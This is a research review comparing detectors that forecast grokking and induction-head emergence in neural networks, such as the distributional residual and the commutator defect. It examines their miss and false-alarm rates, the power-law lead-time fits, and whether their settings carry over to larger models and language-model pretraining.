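No published study appears to have run the same detectors on several of the testbeds described here, such as modular arithmetic, sparse parity and induction heads. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* applies one scoring method to 466 grokking runs and to induction heads in language models, but it uses different signals for the two, so the timing can't be compared between them.

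*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* is the closest study. It follows the same two signals on three grokking tasks: modular arithmetic, predicting how deeply brackets are nested (Dyck), and translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN). One signal is the gradient-order statistic that Xu introduced. The other is the share of the weights' movement that lies along its first principal component, and the event is the step at which this share starts to fall.

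The gradient-order alarm came before the onset of grokking (98% test accuracy at three consecutive evaluations) on all three tasks, although it never fired in one SCAN run that grokked. The principal-component share started to fall before grokking on modular arithmetic and Dyck. In one Dyck run, it peaked at step 600 and the network grokked at step 2,900. On SCAN, the share kept rising through the transition and afterwards. The two detectors therefore agreed on the order of events on modular arithmetic and Dyck but disagreed on SCAN. The architecture changed along with the task, so either could explain the disagreement.

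A direct comparison on modular arithmetic would need less new work. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) logs Fourier concentration, the weight norm and a measure closely related to the class-distance ratio every 50 epochs of the same runs. It also has a useful control, in which a plain network starts from the same weights as an altered one and is rescaled throughout training to match its weight norm. If two such runs grok at different times, a weight-norm detector will still fire at the same step in both, so any detector that tracks the difference in timing must be using something other than the weight norm.

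## Do settings tuned on small models carry over?

A detector is useful on a new training run only if its threshold, baseline window and other settings still work there. Researchers usually choose these settings on small networks, where retraining takes little compute and they can tell when each transition happened.

A new run may differ from the tuning runs only in its random seed, or it may have different training settings (such as the learning rate), a different task or architecture, or a much larger network. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tests several of these changes separately. It fixes two constants at one combination of learning rate, weight decay and modulus, then uses them to predict the grokking delay in 46 runs at 14 other combinations. Some of these have new training settings, some a new modulus and some a network without attention. One of the prediction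 methods needs a measurement from after grokking, so it serves only as a baseline.

Other studies cover different parts of this range:

| Study | New seeds | New training settings | New tasks | New architectures | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | yes | share of data used for training | multiplication, other moduli | image network, alarms not scored | up to 3 layers, alarm rates not given |
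| Xu | yes | learning rate, weight decay | several operations | no | 3 layers instead of 2, in two runs |
| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | yes | learning rate | brackets, SCAN | changed with the task | up to 1.5 million parameters |
| *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* | yes | no | two, for the simpler network | no | no |
| *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* | yes | learning rate, batch size | new synthetic languages | no | slightly wider networks, public language models |

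### The distributional residual

The detector of Wang and colleagues looks for periods when a network's answers stop changing in a regular way. It works in five steps.

1. Every two training steps, record the log-probability of the correct answer on each of the same 100 training questions.
2. Reduce the 100 values to 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.
3. Join several consecutive sets of quantiles into one long list, which describes a short stretch of training.
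4. Within a window of 500 steps, find the matrix that best predicts each list from the one before, and keep only its leading patterns of change.
5. Starting from the first list, apply those patterns repeatedly to reconstruct the window, and compare the result with the real values.

The distributional residual is the relative error of this reconstruction:

residual = √(sum of squared errors) / √(sum of squared real values)

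When each measurement is a single number, the matrix is a multiplier. The values 8, 4, 2, 1 halve each time, so a multiplier of 0.5 reproduces them exactly and the residual is 0. For 8, 4, 2, 6, the best multiplier is 0.62, which gives 8, 5.0, 3.1 and 1.9, with a residual of 0.40.

The calculation needs no test answers, which is an advantage over the class-distance ratio. But a high residual shows only that the network's answers are changing irregularly, not why. In runs that grokked, the residual peaked about 700 to 1,000 steps after test accuracy passed 99%, so any warning has to come from the early part of its rise.

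### Misses and false alarms

Wang and colleagues picked their alarm rule, shown in the second row below, by rough judgement rather than tuning. They tested it on new seeds alongside two simpler rules that need only one crossing.

| Rule | Caught in time | False alarms | Correct alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 10 | 1,068 steps |
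| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 5 | not given |

Raising an alarm in every run would have been right in 5 of 17 runs, or 29% of the time. Alarms from the chosen rule were right 40% of the time. The strictest rule does no better and misses most of the transitions. If only one run in 20 grokked, the chosen rule's alarms would be right about 8% of the time, assuming the same hit and false-alarm rates.

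These rates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the chosen rule's hit rate runs from 28% to 99.5%, and the interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 21% to 79%. Some of the false alarms may have come from networks that would have grokked eventually, because all runs stopped at 6,000 steps and some networks without weight decay have generalised only after 500,000.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) looks much better, at about 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a run that grokked scores higher than one that didn't. The detector ordered 56 of the 60 such pairs (5 × 12) correctly.

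That ranking can't come from the same scores as the alarms in the table. The strictest rule missed three runs that grokked and fired in three that didn't. If the ranking used the same scores, it would put at least nine pairs in the wrong order, but it has only four. The most likely explanation is timing, because an alarm after onset counts as a miss, while a ranking of whole runs need not depend on when the residual rose.

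The AUROC also depends on the score used to rank the runs. On a pool of 22 runs, ranking by the highest residual predicted which runs would grok with an AUROC of only 0.41, slightly worse than chance. Ranking the same runs by total weight norm gave an AUROC of 0.98.

### The same rule on other seeds, sizes and tasks

On seeds that Wang and colleagues had already used, the rule raised no alarms in 16 runs, missing all 5 that grokked and giving no false alarms in the other 11. If both sets of runs had the same underlying alarm rate, a split as uneven as alarms in 10 of 17 runs against 0 of 16 would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The two sets must therefore differ in some way, but the paper doesn't identify how.

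Wang and colleagues also set the threshold on the old seeds, aiming for a 50% false-alarm rate, and applied it to new ones. The residual detected 3 of the 4 runs that grokked, with a median lead of 274 steps. The weight norm raised no alarms before onset, despite its high AUROC. Even a near-perfect AUROC on finished runs doesn't guarantee a threshold that works on new ones.

The residual's scale changes with the size of the network. These are average peaks on modular addition:

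| Network | No weight decay | Weight decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 64 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.780 | 0.625 |
| 3 layers, width 256 | 0.815 | 0.837 |

An alarm at a residual of 0.5 could work on the middle network but would rarely fire on the smallest. In the two smaller networks, the runs without weight decay had higher peaks, even though they didn't generalise. Comparing each run with its own baseline is meant to solve this problem, but nobody can tell whether it does without alarm rates for the smallest and largest networks.

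The same rule still fired in modular multiplication runs that grokked, but it gave less warning. It failed in some other cases, including addition with half the table as training data. The image classification test shows only that the calculation can be run on a different kind of network, because none of its eight short runs grokked.

### The commutator defect

The gradient-order statistic that Xu uses has a name, the commutator defect. To compute it, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the two steps in the opposite order:

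defect = distance between the two end points / (length of step A × length of step B)

Both step lengths are measured from the starting weights. On a loss surface with a constant slope, the order makes no difference and the defect is 0.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, both equal to 1. The loss is ½x² on batch A and xy on batch B, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on A and then B moves the weights to (0.80, 0.91), while the reverse order moves them to (0.81, 0.90). These points are 0.0141 apart. From the starting point, the step on A has length 0.1 and the step on B has length 0.141. Dividing the distance by the product of these lengths gives a defect of 1. The defect is still 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, because the division cancels the effect of the learning rate.

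Each pair of batches requires four gradient calculations. Taking the median of five pairs every 100 steps therefore adds about 20% to the training compute if the batches are of normal size.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, applied the alarm rule from modular arithmetic unchanged (ten times the median of the first three measurements, and at least 20).

| | Modular arithmetic | Bracket depth (Dyck) | SCAN commands |
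|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 50 | 2,048 |
| Alarm before grokking | 12 of 12 in the main experiment | 15 of 15 | 11 of 12 |

This is good evidence that the defect usually rises before grokking on different tasks and architectures, but weaker evidence that the rise gives a useful warning. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three Dyck alarms came at step 200, although the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Measurements were at least 100 steps apart, so step 200 was at most the third measurement, which means these alarms fell inside the window that sets the baseline.

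Changing the learning rate exposed more misses. Xu trained networks on modular arithmetic with six learning rates and three seeds, and the same four operations grokked at every rate. That makes 72 runs if every seed grokked, but only 43 had a detectable rise that Xu could use to analyse lead times. At the highest learning rate, networks grokked after about 200 steps, which left almost no time to measure a baseline.

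### Weight-trajectory concentration

Xu also tracked weight-trajectory concentration, the share of the weights' movement since the start of training that lies along its first principal component. A detector based on this statistic would trigger when the share falls. That works on modular arithmetic and Dyck but not on SCAN, where the share was still rising when the network grokked. Xu suggests that SCAN's encoder and decoder change at different times, which a combined measure would hide.

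The timing of a related signal relative to grokking also depended on the task. The gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrices widened just before grokking in modular arithmetic, but after it on Dyck and SCAN.

The lead on Dyck also depends on how grokking is dated. In the Dyck run described earlier, concentration fell from about 87% to 52%, starting 2,300 steps before test accuracy held at 98% for three evaluations. But elsewhere the paper dates grokking by 95% accuracy. For the same seed and learning rate, that puts grokking at step 600, the step at which concentration peaked, so there is no lead.

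The commutator defect keeps a lead under both definitions. At the learning rates used for this comparison, changing the definition shortens the average lead from 4,733 to 800 steps on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 steps on SCAN.

### Alarms in runs that never generalise

In Xu's first paper, the defect rose far past the alarm threshold even on two operations that never generalise. The rise was comparable when the other four operations were trained without weight decay, and those runs did not generalise either. The second paper nevertheless calls the defect a "robust, architecture-agnostic, and causally implicated early-warning signal".

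A threshold high enough to exclude the controls would also delay the warning. In the main experiment, every run that grokked eventually exceeded 500 times its baseline, while the controls, two operations that never generalised, stayed below 50. But Xu points out that the curves overlap early on and separate only in hindsight. Xu doesn't report how much later the warning would come.

The threshold would also have to suit other learning rates. The highest defect was about 10,000 at the slowest rate and 20 to 60 at the fastest. At the fastest rate, the highest defect may therefore barely reach the existing minimum of 20 and may not reach a higher threshold.

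The second paper reports no false positives in six controls on Dyck and SCAN, but it counts a control as a false positive when it groks, whether or not the alarm fires. So the false-alarm rate on these tasks is still unknown.

Experiments that changed the defect directly also gave mixed results. Increasing it with a single large push halved the time to grokking on Dyck, had no effect on modular arithmetic, and prevented grokking within the training limit on SCAN. Suppressing the related gradient directions delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This supports a link between those directions and grokking, but it doesn't make the alarm more specific.

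### The lead-time power law

Xu fitted the alarms' lead times with a power law:

lead time = C × (grokking time)^α

The exponent α was 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu takes values above 1 to mean that the warning time grows faster than the time to grokking, which would make the detector most useful in slow runs.

The problem with relating lead time to grokking time is that lead time is grokking time minus alarm time, so grokking time appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose an alarm always fires at step 600. The lead is 1,100 steps for a network that groks at step 1,700 and 114,400 steps for one that groks at step 115,000. The lead grows 104-fold while grokking time grows 68-fold, which gives an exponent of ln 104 / ln 68, or about 1.10.

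Fixed alarms fit all 11 SCAN runs about as well as the real ones do:

| Alarm | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | 1.18 | 0.990 |
| Always at step 600 | 1.10 | 0.996 |
| Always at step 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.985 |

An exponent above 1 appears whenever alarm times increase more slowly than grokking times, so it can't show that the detector is measuring anything related to the coming transition.

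Plotting alarm time against grokking time is a better test, because the two are measured separately. In the same SCAN runs, alarm time grows only as the 0.28th power of grokking time (R² = 0.56), so the alarm comes about 21% later in a network that takes twice as long to grok. Even this weak relationship may come from the learning rate, since a lower rate slows most changes in the weights.

Comparing runs with the same learning rate removes that effect. On SCAN at a rate of 0.0005, two alarms came at step 1,500, but one network grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. On Dyck at 0.0001, the order was completely reversed:

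| Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 |

Three runs could easily fall in this order by chance, but they don't support using the alarm to predict when a network will grok.

The fitted law also fails for runs that grok late. For SCAN, C is 0.149, so the predicted lead exceeds the grokking time when grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training started.

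### Thresholds that depend on the task

Other grokking detectors have similar problems with absolute thresholds. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) forecasts grokking from an entropy measure that falls during training. Its final forecasts were within 20% of the true time in all ten seeds, and the first accurate ones came an average of 12,370 steps before grokking. But the critical value was about 0.609 for arithmetic modulo 97 and 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects, so a detector set to fire at 0.609 would fire too late on permutations. The paper treats the value as specific to the settings it tested. Golwala avoids absolute values by using 2.5 times the baseline on both kinds of task, but that rule has the baseline problems described earlier.

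*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested what happens when the relationship between a statistic and grokking changes. Its author, Howe, tuned detectors on ordinary runs of an image-classification task, then tried them on runs with altered training, some of which held the weight norm fixed. On the altered runs, the median lead of a weight-norm detector fell to zero. A detector that combined several measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, but it also failed on the altered runs, because the changes to training disrupted the measurements that suppressed its false alarms.

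A simpler measure of the network's internal representations kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that only looked as if they would grok. Fitted thresholds didn't transfer between modular arithmetic and images in either direction. Adding a weight-norm limit taken from earlier research, rather than a fitted one, preserved a lead of 12,400 steps in the altered runs. This suggests that knowledge of why a network groks may transfer better than a fitted threshold.

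### From synthetic languages to pretraining

No published study appears to have tuned a grokking detector on small tasks and then tested it with the same settings on language-model pretraining. Xu lists billion-parameter language models as untested, and Wang and colleagues limit their claims to modular arithmetic.

The closest test concerns induction heads. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic language and fixed a rule from the results. The alarm fires when the highest previous-token score in the first layer reaches 0.10, and the rule predicts that induction will emerge 825 to 1,125 steps later. Howe then applied it to new networks without changing it:

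| Change | Predictions correct | False alarms in runs that couldn't learn induction |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language in which the previous token is useful for other reasons | – | 10 of 10 |

The last row matters most for real language models because the previous word also helps predict ordinary text. When the detector also required an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation as the previous-token signal, all ten false alarms disappeared and the median lead was 1,900 steps.

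The predicted delay also failed to carry over to new training settings. Halving the learning rate made the actual delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 84%. When Howe restated the rule as a fraction, it was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate. On SCAN, by comparison, the commutator alarm came from 3% to 56% of the way to grokking.

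Howe then looked for the same order of events in public language models, with a threshold of 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for the advantage in copying repeated text. In the five Pythia model sets examined, the previous-token score was already about 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when the copying advantage was only 0.02 nats. One checkpoint later, that advantage was 9.7 nats. The two OLMo generations showed the same order:

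| Model | Tokens | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Copying threshold passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

The gaps between checkpoints are too wide to test the predicted delay. For OLMo-2, copying could have emerged just after 1 billion tokens or nearly 20 billion tokens later. Each configuration had only one run, and every model learned induction, so these models can't provide a false-alarm rate.
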